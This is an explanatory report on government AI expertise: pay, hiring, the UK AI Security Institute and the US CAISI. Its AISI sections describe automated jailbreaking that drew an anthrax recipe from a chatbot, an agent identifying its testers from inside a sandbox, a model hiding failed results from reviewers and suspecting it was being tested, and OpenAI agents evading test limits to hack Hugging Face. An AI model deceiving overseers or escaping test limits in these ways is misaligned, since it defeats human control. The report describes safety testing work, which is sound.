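# Building AI expertise in government: staff, pay, and the bodies that advise, regulate and audit

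## What governments need AI specialists for, and why they are hard to hire

AI expertise in government means knowledge of how artificial intelligence works, what it can do and how it fails, held by public bodies' own staff or by people they can call on. It is part of state capacity, a government's practical ability to carry out its decisions. Governments have employed statisticians and software engineers for decades, but since 2023 many have also sought people who understand frontier AI, a term for the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the companies that build them. Few people have ever worked on such models, and most of them work for companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which pay far more than ordinary public pay scales allow. Governments have tried several solutions, including research institutes with special pay rules, short hiring drives, and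 outside auditors who work under public supervision.

### Four kinds of work

The specialists in these bodies advise decision-makers, regulate companies, audit, or build and run AI systems for public use.

An adviser turns technical material into something a minister or legislator can act on. In an ordinary week, an adviser might read the documentation for a new model, call two academics about a claim in it, write a short note on whether the claim matters for a bill, and sit in on a meeting with the model's developer to notice which questions its staff avoid. Without an adviser, the best-informed person at such a meeting usually works for the developer, and politicians cannot tell a real advance from a good demonstration. An advisory body's work helps only if people with power listen, because the body cannot compel anyone to act.

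A regulator has legal power to demand information, set conditions or impose penalties. Its technical staff spend their time drafting requests for documents, reading the replies and telling the lawyers whether a company's test results support the company's conclusions. An agency without such staff asks for the wrong documents, cannot tell a full answer from a partial one, and risks losing in court once the company's engineers give evidence.

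Auditors check whether an organisation did what it should have done. State audit offices, the independent public bodies that check how government spends money and runs its programmes, examine the AI that ministries use. Private auditors examine an AI company's models or safety practices. In either setting, an auditor might spend a week sampling cases that a system handled, comparing them with the files, and asking staff why they overrode the system or why they never did. An auditor who cannot read code or test logs can confirm little more than that a policy document exists, so a faulty system may go on rejecting valid claims for years.

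Engineers who build AI for public use watch caseworkers try a prototype, fix what broke, and test whether a cheaper model would do as well. The UK's Incubator for AI, a team of about 60, does this work across government. According to Wani's *How to build an AI team in government* (2026), one of the Incubator's tools could cut the time for most planning applications from eight weeks to four. Some AI jobs in government involve more persuasion than coding. The Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of the UK government, wanted a director to champion, coordinate and track AI use across departments, according to Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office offers up to £163k for AI innovation director* (2026). A department without such staff buys what suppliers offer and finds out late whether it works.

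Advisers, regulators and auditors all rely on evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute's summary of guidance from an international network of institutes, outlines the work. The evaluator first decides what the test is for and chooses suitable benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. To make results comparable, the evaluator must then fix how the model generates its answers and how to score them. The next step is elicitation, which means trying repeatedly to draw out the model's best performance, because a model that fails with one set of instructions may succeed with a better one. The evaluator also keeps logs and looks for bugs, since a crash in the testing software can look like a failure by the model. France's institute advises teams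 short of time and computing power to decide first whose decision the result will inform and what result would change it, then to begin with light tests and go deeper only where those find something. A generalist official would struggle to check most of these choices.

### The information gap

Evaluators can test only the models they have access to. AI companies have unreleased models, and results from testing them, that outsiders cannot see. Their job advertisements give some idea of how much. The tasks in Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* include assessing models before deployment and writing safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI's *Research Engineer / Research Scientist / AI Systems Engineer, RSI* is for a team building AI that speeds up, and ultimately conducts, OpenAI's own research. Part of the job is to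 measure effects on "the safety of internal deployments", meaning AI used inside the company. The person hired for OpenAI's *Research Engineer, Codex* would debug serious failures in models at or near release. People in these jobs can learn what is wrong with a model well before any official does.

Advertisements are indirect evidence. They show that the companies have the knowledge, but not how much of it they share. Some of it does reach outsiders, as when Anthropic's researchers coordinate with outside evaluators.

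Agreements or laws can give a government access to models and documents, but not the know-how of somebody who has done the job, such as which test a laboratory would have run or which answer sounds evasive. The quickest way to get that know-how is to hire from a laboratory. But methods change so fast that if a government hires one good cohort and then stops, it will fall behind within a few years. Hiring from industry also creates a revolving door, the movement of staff between a public body and the industry it oversees. Officials may go easy on a company they have just left or hope to join, and there is no obvious way to bring in the knowledge without some of that risk.

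Many governments have responded by setting up a national institute to study and test advanced models. Britain and the United States announced theirs in November 2023. A network of such bodies, set up in 2024, now has members in Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to AISI. *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, the mission statement published by Canada's industry department, ISED, commits them to work together on research, testing and guidance. The members are of different kinds, and the EU's AI Office, for example, is a regulator. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The members confirmed the change at talks in San Diego, according to the UK government's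 *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

### How public pay and hiring work

Most governments pay by grade. Each grade has a salary range, and a post's grade depends on its responsibilities, often on how many people and how much money its holder manages, and hardly at all on what the holder's skills would earn elsewhere. The main US federal scale has fifteen grades of ten steps each. In Washington, the Office of Personnel Management's *Salary Table 2026-DCB* starts grade 13 at $121,785 and grade 15, the highest, at $169,279. In Britain, the UK government's *Practitioner Guidance on the 2026-27 Senior Civil Service Pay Framework* (2026) sets salaries of £86,000 to £117,800 for deputy directors, £105,000 to £162,500 for directors and £135,000 to £208,100 for directors general. Only 1.5% of British civil servants hold senior posts of this kind, according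 to Civil Service World's *Civil Service Statistics* (2026). To hire an excellent engineer who manages nobody, a department must therefore either offer a middling salary or spend time arguing, before it can advertise the job, that the post belongs among the top 1.5%.

Legal limits hold down pay at the top of the scale. In the Washington table, steps 6 to 10 of grade 15 all pay $197,200, because the law limits them to a rate for political appointees; at the usual increments, step 10 would pay about $220,000. Agencies can pay executives and senior scientific staff up to $228,000. *January 2026 Pay Adjustments* (Kupor, 2025) puts the separate limit on total pay for the year at $253,100 for most staff and $292,300 for some executives and senior specialists. In Britain, departments that want to pay more than £174,000 must, with some exceptions, get approval from a Treasury minister before they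 advertise, which can delay hiring.

AISI uses a technical allowance, a payment on top of base salary for scarce technical skills, to bring its offers closer to the market. However, rules on allowances can prevent departments from using them to recruit. Britain's Pivotal Role Allowance for senior staff has no upper limit for an individual, but departments may use it only to keep people they already employ. They must show that the person is likely to leave, pay in instalments as the person meets milestones, review the case every six months and normally keep total spending on the allowance under 0.5% of their senior pay bill.

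Pensions make government jobs more attractive. Social Security Scotland's *Salary and benefits* advertises a civil service pension with employer contributions from 28% of salary. At that rate, the employer of a British director at the top of the pay range contributes at least £45,500 a year, bringing the package to about £208,000. But a 28-year-old who plans to stay two years has little reason to prefer money at retirement to shares now.

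The remaining terms have more to do with time:

- **Fixed-term contracts** let a government fill a post without promising a career, sometimes faster and at a better rate. The EU calls many of its staff on such terms contract agents. The specialist has to start looking for the next job before the contract runs out.
- **Open competition** means that the employer advertises the post publicly and scores every applicant against the same criteria. It guards against ministers hiring their friends. It also means that a manager who meets the ideal candidate in March cannot make an offer in March, unless a hiring exception, a legal route round the normal rules, applies.
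- **Security clearance** is an official check on a person's background, finances and foreign ties. It can take months, during which the candidate may accept another job. Citizenship rules shut out others entirely, whereas Anthropic's advertisement promises "every reasonable effort" to get a visa for anyone to whom it makes an offer.

### What the laboratories pay

Three companies' advertisements allow a comparison. The two OpenAI posts involve training and testing models. Anthropic's San Francisco post is for safety research, and its *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science, London* (2026) offers similar work in Britain. Google DeepMind's *Senior Research Scientist, Gemini Release Evaluations, DeepMind* (2026) is perhaps the nearest private equivalent to a government evaluator's job, while its *Research Scientist, Gemini Personal Intelligence* is closer to product research.

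| Post | Yearly salary | On top of salary |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Codex | $380,000–$500,000 | Shares, bonuses for some staff |
| OpenAI, research automation | $295,000–$445,000 | Shares |
| Anthropic, safety research, San Francisco | $350,000–$500,000 | Shares |
| Anthropic, safety research, London | £250,000–£270,000 | |
| Google DeepMind, release evaluations | $174,000–$252,000 | Shares, 15% bonus target |
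| DeepMind, research scientist | $141,000–$244,000 | Shares, bonus |
| US federal grade 15, Washington (OPM) | $169,279–$197,200 | Pension |
| UK AI innovation director (Civil Service World) | Up to £163,000 | Pension |

The gap in salary alone is large but not extreme. The bottom of OpenAI's Codex range is nearly twice the grade-15 ceiling, and Anthropic's London researchers start at about one and a half times the most that the Cabinet Office offered a director. There is hardly a gap with Google, because the grade-15 ceiling falls within both of its advertised ranges. Some posts pay much more. One Anthropic advertisement offered $500,000 to $850,000 and favoured people who had built training environments for models.

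Shares make up most of the gap between company and government pay. Fortune (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI's share-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025. Somebody at the bottom of the Codex salary range with an average award would receive about $1.9 million a year, more than seven times the total that US law allows most federal employees. *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) gives the average cost of an Anthropic employee as $106,920 a month, based on the company's prospectus. That is nearly $1.3 million a year, well above any salary in the advertisements, so shares presumably account for much of it.

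When Anthropic floated on the stock market in November 2026, its employees' holdings averaged about $44 million each, according to *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026). That wealth built up over several years as the company's value rose, so a recruit who joins at a valuation of $1.5 trillion cannot expect the same. Fore also puts the stakes of the seven co-founders at about $19.9 billion each; if the total includes them, everyone else averages about $17.5 million. Still, a government trying to recruit from Anthropic in 2026 is often talking to people who no longer need a salary, which may make some of them easier to hire.

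Private pay offers also rise faster than public ones. Anthropic once advertised a safety job in San Francisco at $315,000 to $340,000, and by March 2026 it had raised the top of the range to $500,000, an increase of 47%. Senior British civil servants got a 2.5% raise in 2026. The FDA union's *Pay progression for Senior Civil Servants is welcome* notes that the government let departments raise pay for the grades below them by up to 3.5% on average. Most of the evidence on whether closing the pay gap would be enough comes from US financial regulators and Singapore.

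### Reasons to come, and reasons not to

Some people accept the pay cut because government work has other attractions. A government tester may get to examine models from several rival companies, which employees of those companies seldom can. An adviser's note can change a law. Public researchers are also free from product deadlines and can spend months on a question with no commercial value, whereas OpenAI wants Codex researchers who "care about product impact". Wani's first lesson from the Incubator for AI is to pay people well and also give them a strong purpose, room to act, hard but feasible tasks, less bureaucracy, and a technical career ladder, so that good engineers can be promoted without becoming managers.

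Private employers can also offer a sense of purpose. Anthropic offers safety research, and Fore reports that the company has tried to favour recruits who care more about the work than the money. These are the people a government would most like to hire.

Despite these attractions, slow hiring and insecure contracts can deter candidates, who may wait months for a smaller offer and then depend on next year's budget to keep the job. A new minister can also redirect or close an institute. The US centre for testing AI models, which began as the AI Safety Institute, lost that name in June 2025 after a change of president. Kupor reminds agencies to warn executives, senior specialists and anyone else with basic pay of $197,220 or more that legal restrictions will apply to them after they leave government. A researcher who plans to return to a laboratory after two years in public service has to consider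 these restrictions before accepting.

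## The UK AI Security Institute: a research body inside a ministry

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government body that tests the most capable AI models, often before their release, and advises ministers on the risks. It cannot compel a company to do anything. Because it is part of a ministry, civil service rules govern whom it can hire and what it can pay, and it has needed special permission to depart from them. In May 2026 it had roughly 100 employees and £360 million in government funding, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

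### From taskforce to institute

The institute goes back to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak told The New York Times that the pace of AI development had surprised even the three executives. The government first set up a Frontier AI Taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when Sunak hosted a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, co-founded the institute and was its chair in May 2026. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* presented it alongside other public investments, including Isambard-AI, a supercomputer for British research.

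Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government elected in 2024, told technology companies that a coming AI bill would turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day, according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*. The bill never came, and the institute is still part of a ministry. In February 2025 Kyle renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. He told the chair of the House of Commons science committee that the new name better matched the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse (Kyle, 2025, *Letter AI Security Institute*). The work seems to have changed less than the name, since within a month the institute had published its approach to both misuse and loss of control, meaning AI that people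 can no longer direct or stop.

Even the parent ministry is changing. The AI Security Institute still describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. But in September 2026 the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, addressed a letter to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, at the Cabinet Office and a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

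On 23 October 2026, five days before the Budget, the government announced another £120 million for the institute and £100 million for a new laboratory to detect and track biological threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If none of the £120 million was in the earlier total, the institute's backing now totals £480 million. That is a running total, so comparing it with the roughly $10 million its US counterpart was due for 2026 alone overstates the institute's lead. The Budget as a whole put an extra £500 million into testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). That sum presumably includes the institute's £120 million.

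The institute's leadership has also changed. In May 2026 its interim director was Adam Beaumont, formerly a top AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency. By November it had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. Jade Leung, who had helped set up the institute and build its research teams, left two full-time jobs at the end of September, as its chief technology officer and as the prime minister's adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) attributes the move to personal circumstances. Leung stayed on as vice-chair and has a part-time fellowship at Stanford University. The institute's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, now lists Geoffrey Irving as former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as former research director. A legislator planning a bill against superintelligent AI wrote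 in PoliticsHome that Irving had served "until recently".

Those departures matter more to a small research body than they would to an ordinary directorate, because a researcher considering leaving a laboratory for a smaller salary will want to know who their colleagues would be. The institute still uses endorsements from Irving and Gal on the same careers page to attract applicants.

### Base salary and allowance

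Technical recruits receive a base salary and a technical talent allowance. The allowance is ordinary income, which they receive with their salary and can spend on anything. Each job advertisement lists the amounts.

The institute makes a pension contribution of 28.97% of base salary and nothing on the allowance. For example, if an employee is paid £145,000, made up of £68,770 in base salary and £76,230 in allowance, the allowance is 53% of pay. The institute then contributes £19,923 to the pension, about 14% of total pay, which brings the package to £164,923. Applying the same rate to the full £145,000 would cost £42,007, so the split saves the government about £22,000 a year on each such employee.

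The £145,000 ceiling was still in place in May 2026, when The New York Times reported that nobody below the senior leaders could earn more. That is generous by civil service standards, since it exceeds the ordinary maximum for a deputy director and the institute can offer it to somebody who manages nobody. But it is only 58% of the lowest salary Anthropic advertised for safety researchers in London, before any shares. Many staff turned down packages worth millions for what some of them call a "tour of duty" in government.

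The allowance probably works best on people who already wanted to join but could not have afforded to live in London on a base salary of £68,770.

### How the institute hires without an open competition

Even candidates who would accept a ministry's salary may take another job before it can make an offer. In this field, people normally go from application to starting work in one week, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). In 2024 the institute asked for help from the Commission, the regulator responsible for fair and open competition for civil service jobs.

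The legal basis for the arrangement is section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, which lets the Commission exempt an appointment from fair and open competition if the needs of the civil service justify it, or if the appointment lets somebody take part in a government employment initiative. The ministry made a business case on the first ground, arguing that the team had to start work fast to meet an urgent goal and that nobody elsewhere in government had the skills. These exceptions give a department access to specialists for a fixed period, so they suit temporary posts better than long-term careers.

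The Commission and the institute then piloted an arrangement called "Class Approvals". The Commission approves a class of appointments in advance, and the institute fills them within agreed limits. The limits cover the type of role and the selection process, which must include technical and behavioural interviews. At first the institute could hire only a few people this way, and it reported regularly to the Commission, which checked that it was meeting the conditions. Once satisfied, the Commission expanded the pilot and raised the number of exceptions the ministry could use, a process it calls "earned autonomy". It has since extended the approach to other organisations.

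Candidates for technical jobs still send a CV and a short statement, complete one or two skills assessments, such as a coding test, and have two to four interviews, one of them with the leadership. That would be hard to fit into a week, and the Commission does not report how long the institute now takes or how many people it has hired through the exceptions. The Commission also designed the scheme, so it has an interest in calling it a success. The extension to other bodies is better evidence, because a regulator whose job is to protect open competition would have had little reason to spread a system that was letting in friends of ministers.

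As one safeguard, the Commission publishes every exception it approves at Pay Band 2, the grade of director, and above. Most of the institute's researchers presumably rank lower, so outsiders can check how it chose a director more easily than how it chose a researcher who tests models for dangerous biological knowledge.

The institute also has more freedom than most of government to hire foreigners. It can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, but its other staff must meet the usual civil service rules, for example by having Commonwealth citizenship or settled status. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American, leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, and went there after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. Security vetting can still hold up recent arrivals, because the lower levels usually require at least two years of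 recent residence in Britain and the highest usually requires ten. They can start on work that needs no vetting, but may have to wait years for anything highly classified.

### What the staff produce

The institute is best known for testing models before their release. With its US counterpart, it tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, publishing the results in November and December 2024 respectively. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but kept it from the public for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws in the world's networks. The institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to get access for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. It found some further improvement on capture-the-flag challenges, which are self-contained hacking puzzles, and a significant improvement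 on simulated attacks with many steps. One of these simulations is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human about 20 hours.

The result did not show that Mythos would break into a well-defended company unaided, because the testers had given it explicit instructions and access to the systems it attacked, under controlled conditions. The institute said so itself, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. It also found that the model did better with more computing power, which suggested that the test had not reached the limit of the model's abilities. The findings came out in time to affect policy, and two ministers soon wrote an open letter urging company boards to take responsibility for cybersecurity themselves.

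Davies's team looks for ways to make a model do what its developer has trained it to refuse. The New York Times watched four of its members ask a chatbot how to make anthrax. When the chatbot refused, they used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, and it eventually gave them a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. They took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. The institute says it has found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it has tested, including Claude and Google's Gemini.

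The team passes such weaknesses to the developer, which, according to Davies, then tries to fix them and reports back. Narayan likewise says in the government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the institute helps developers find and fix vulnerabilities before a model is widely used. Both speakers have reason to stress the successes, and a fix that stops one attack may not stop the next. Since the team still gets through every model's defences, its work has probably made attacks slower and harder without making any model secure.

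The institute also publishes research. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* drew together two years of test results, and the journal *Science* published its large experiments on how chatbots change people's political opinions. In another study, the institute measured how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed ones at hacking. The lag was six to ten months for most of 2025, then shrank to four to seven. Governments can use that estimate directly when deciding how long they have to prepare for a new hacking capability.

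In April 2026 the AI Security Institute put an AI agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, on the institute's research platform and tried to hide from the agent where it was. The agent still worked out the institute's name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. The result points to a weakness in testing, because an AI system that can tell who is testing it may behave better than it would elsewhere. The institute is also studying whether models do this.

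The institute keeps much of its research private, sharing it only with certain agencies and companies. Publishing a working method for defeating a model's safeguards, for example, could help people misuse the model. But this secrecy means that outsiders, including Parliament, can judge the institute only by the work it chooses to disclose.

### The letter of 29 November 2026

The institute's most prominent piece of advice so far is de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, which is four pages long. Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, read two passages from it to a committee of senior MPs on 30 November, and the government published it that afternoon. Liam Byrne, one of the MPs present, posted a transcript of the session in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Longer extracts appear in Faisal (2026), *UK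 Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*.

The directors' argument starts from companies' use of AI to build their next models. There is evidence that this speeds up the work. The letter cites OpenAI, which valued the use of its research agents in September at roughly twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares, and Anthropic, which reported that AI led 26% of its research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The directors call it "highly uncertain" how far the trend will go. At the extreme, AI could build more capable AI without human involvement, which is known as recursive self-improvement.

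According to the letter, there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model always does what its developers intend. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) also quotes the letter as saying that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be good enough for much more capable systems. If AI does more of the development, progress could speed up just as people become less able to monitor it.

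The institute's tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, a model released that month, support this part of the argument. Faisal reports that the model hid failed results from its reviewers. The testers also had it check transcripts containing known safety violations. It missed violations in 19% of them, and in 51% when it could also see the chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it acts. That is a bad sign for any plan to use AI to supervise AI, because seeing the reasoning should make a reviewer's job easier. In 85% of runs the model suspected it was being tested, so it may behave differently in ordinary use.

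The directors write that they "believe, though remain highly uncertain", that on present trends AI could improve faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, potentially causing serious harm. Press coverage made the letter sound a little firmer. The Straits Times attributes to it the statement that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", but in Byrne's transcript those words are Burnham's own comment between the two quotations.

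Burnham responded with four "guardrails" for an international agreement: human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, checks by independent experts, and the use of AI for good. Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to sign a "Manchester Compact" based on them. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. The response gave the institute more work. The Prime Minister's Office said that it would publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, due on 14 and 15 December, and offered the institute's expertise to other countries and to AI companies that want independent evaluations.

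It is hard to say how much of this came from the letter. Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda, and he had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind the day before the letter was dated. When Byrne asked about the companies, Burnham said the announcement had come from those conversations as well as from the institute. The letter probably influenced the timing and tone, and it gave the prime minister test results from the government's own staff to compare with what the companies said about themselves. Burnham's AI safety announcements that day do not compel companies to do anything.

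### Powers and access

Critics had been pointing out for some time that the institute lacked powers of compulsion. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government planned to give it statutory powers. The minister, Feryal Clark, avoided a yes or no answer and said existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point of use. That October a peer asked about binding regulatory functions, and Baroness Lloyd gave much the same answer. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records both exchanges.

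The government's position makes sense for many products. A medical regulator knows far more about hospitals than the institute does, and can judge an AI diagnostic tool as it would any other device. But the position does not help much with dangers that arise inside a laboratory before there is a product. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents got round the limits of a test by communicating through an unauthorised message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. No regulator of hospitals or banks could have prevented it. In the September letter, Onwurah asked Narayan whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still enough and what rules required anyone to report such an incident.

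Narayan answered publicly at the Labour Party conference that autumn. The minister argued that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. Narayan therefore saw no point in "a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, that this overstated the law, because owners of copied material can sue a developer, which is different from the state forbidding the training. A larger problem with Narayan's argument is that Britain is exposed to models trained in other countries, and a British copyright rule does nothing to make those models safe.

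The institute has no legal powers, so it depends on companies for access to their models. Its access has been good so far. It advertises early access to several companies' models as a reason to work there, it has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, and Anthropic gave it access to Mythos when other governments outside the United States had none. In return, companies get free testing by experts who also have contacts in the intelligence agencies. Engineers might be less willing to discuss a model's faults with a body that had the power to punish.

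But the companies decide what the institute sees. Its researchers are not told how developers train and build their top models, according to The New York Times. They can show that a model hides its failures, but they may not be able to find out which part of its training caused this. A company could also withdraw access just when a model became alarming. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow.

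The published record gives little sign that the institute goes easy on AI companies, even though it needs their invitation to test their models. It reports that it has broken the safeguards of every leading model, and in its letter to the prime minister it described failings in a model that OpenAI had only just released. Its unpublished work could look different. When critics question whether the institute is adequate, the government tends to reply that it has the "best-funded, best-resourced security institute globally", as a Cabinet Office spokesperson did in AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. More money lets the institute test more of what companies choose to show it, but it would need a law or a firmer agreement with the companies to be entitled to see the rest.

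### Staff from the laboratories, and pay at the top

The institute recruits from the companies it tests, as well as from universities and the intelligence agencies, so the movement of staff between industry and government is a daily concern. Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake after he joined, to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and was heading for $900 billion by the time Hogarth spoke to The New York Times. A strict rule on shares would protect the institute's independence but shrink the pool of people it can hire, because few potential recruits would make that sacrifice.

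Movement from government to AI companies is harder to control, because a ministry cannot ask people to give up a job they do not yet have. The case that has caused the most trouble in Parliament is that of Matt Clifford, who was formerly the prime minister's adviser on AI and not a member of the institute's staff. He took a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research, much of it involving AI. Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by having Clifford step out of particular decisions. The same question would apply to an evaluator who went back to a laboratory knowing the institute's unpublished methods for testing that laboratory's rivals. The usual defence is that short stays are necessary to keep knowledge current. Financial regulators have a much longer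 record against which to test this claim.

Pay for senior leaders remains a problem. The £145,000 ceiling applies to staff below them, and leaders have different pay rules. A researcher on £145,000 promoted to an ordinary deputy director's job, where pay stops at £117,800, could take a cut of more than £27,000 unless the ministry obtained an exception. Pay may have had nothing to do with the departures of 2026, and Leung certainly left for another reason. But the institute must replace its former chief scientist and research director with people of the same standing, and it is competing for them with the companies whose models they would test.

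## The US centre for testing AI models: CAISI, now CAISSI

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is the smaller American counterpart of Britain's institute. It tests advanced AI models, mainly for dangers to national security, and helps industry write voluntary standards. Like the British institute, it has no legal powers over companies. Until autumn 2026 it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and most documents about it still use that name.

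### Tasks and place in government

The centre belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a science agency in the Commerce Department. NIST maintains the country's official measurement standards and develops ways for companies to test their products. Because it is not a regulator, companies can talk to it easily, but they can also easily ignore it.

The Biden administration set up the centre in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and leading companies agreed to share details of their models with it. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it CAISI and gave it a new mandate. In the *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that people had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations". The centre would keep making voluntary agreements with developers and testing their models, but it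 would concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also compare American systems with those of rival countries and search foreign models for backdoors, which are hidden features that let an outsider misuse a system. Lutnick also gave it the new task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. This is an odd job for a testing body, because it makes the centre an advocate abroad for the companies whose models it tests.

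Unlike the first renaming, the second seems to have changed only the vocabulary. It followed an order of 29 September 2026 in which Trump told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST's general web page on AI, which dates from 2017, is now titled *Super intelligence* and was last modified the day after the order.

The centre's best-known publications are about Chinese models. In September 2025 it reported security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and in May 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro. American businesses could use these reports to decide whether a cheap foreign model was safe to build on.

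The centre also works with private firms on new tests. In February 2025 it signed a research agreement with Scale AI, a company that builds AI evaluations, and chose chemistry as the first subject. The result is DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry that has both beneficial and harmful uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. They typically answered half the questions correctly, and the best answered about two-thirds correctly. Models usually answered even when they had recognised that a question could have a harmful use. Scale keeps the questions private because models do well on tests that were in their training data. The project took 20 months from agreement to publication, which is a long time in this field.

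People in Washington rate the centre's staff highly. The staff include Paul Christiano, the centre's head of AI safety, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI. But the centre is small. According to Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the British institute has more than three times as many staff. That institute had roughly 100 employees in May, so the American centre probably has about 30.

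### The budget

Congress gave the centre $10 million for fiscal 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026). It had received the same amount in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. In a letter asking Congress for more funding, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups compared this with the $55 million for all of NIST's AI research and the $1.85 billion for NIST as a whole.

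Many accounts put the centre's annual budget at $15 million rather than $10 million because they include a loan. The Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to federal agencies' technology, lent the centre $10 million over fiscal 2025 and 2026, or about $5 million a year. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, counts the loan as part of the budget but notes that the fund agreed to it before the centre was renamed in 2025 and for a narrower purpose, mostly tools and tests to help agencies adopt AI safely. Fiscal 2026 ended on 30 September 2026, so the budget may now be back to $10 million.

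In April the administration asked Congress for $27 million for fiscal 2027, an increase of $16 million. According to the House Science Committee's hearing briefing, *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), about $11 million of the increase would go on evaluating American and foreign systems, and $5 million on work that includes "research and publishing of evaluations of frontier models". The request also covers 34 new posts in NIST's AI work, which would roughly double the centre's staff if they all went to the centre. Two months after making the request, the administration stopped the centre from publishing evaluations.

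The same request would cut NIST's total budget by more than half, to $854 million. Two-thirds of that cut comes from ending one-off projects that Congress had added, so the cut to NIST's regular work would be smaller than the total suggests. But the account that funds its laboratories, including the centre, would lose about $115 million, not counting the one-off projects.

Some legislators want to give the centre much more money. Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, sponsored the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would authorise $20 million a year. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026. At a hearing in July, Obernolte told Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, that the centre would eventually need "closer to $100 million a year". Kratsios agreed that it could use more money to recruit specialists for "tours of duty".

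Obernolte had already proposed an amendment to put $100 million into the bill. FedScoop reports that he withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would need. Transformer gives a procedural reason: House rules stop a bill from exceeding the Appropriations Committee's ceiling, which was $20 million. Both reasons may be true. The Great American AI Act, a wider draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, would also authorise $100 million. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the act would let the centre pay critical technical experts more than the general federal scale allows. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money in its yearly budget.

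### Six, eight or ten times less than Britain

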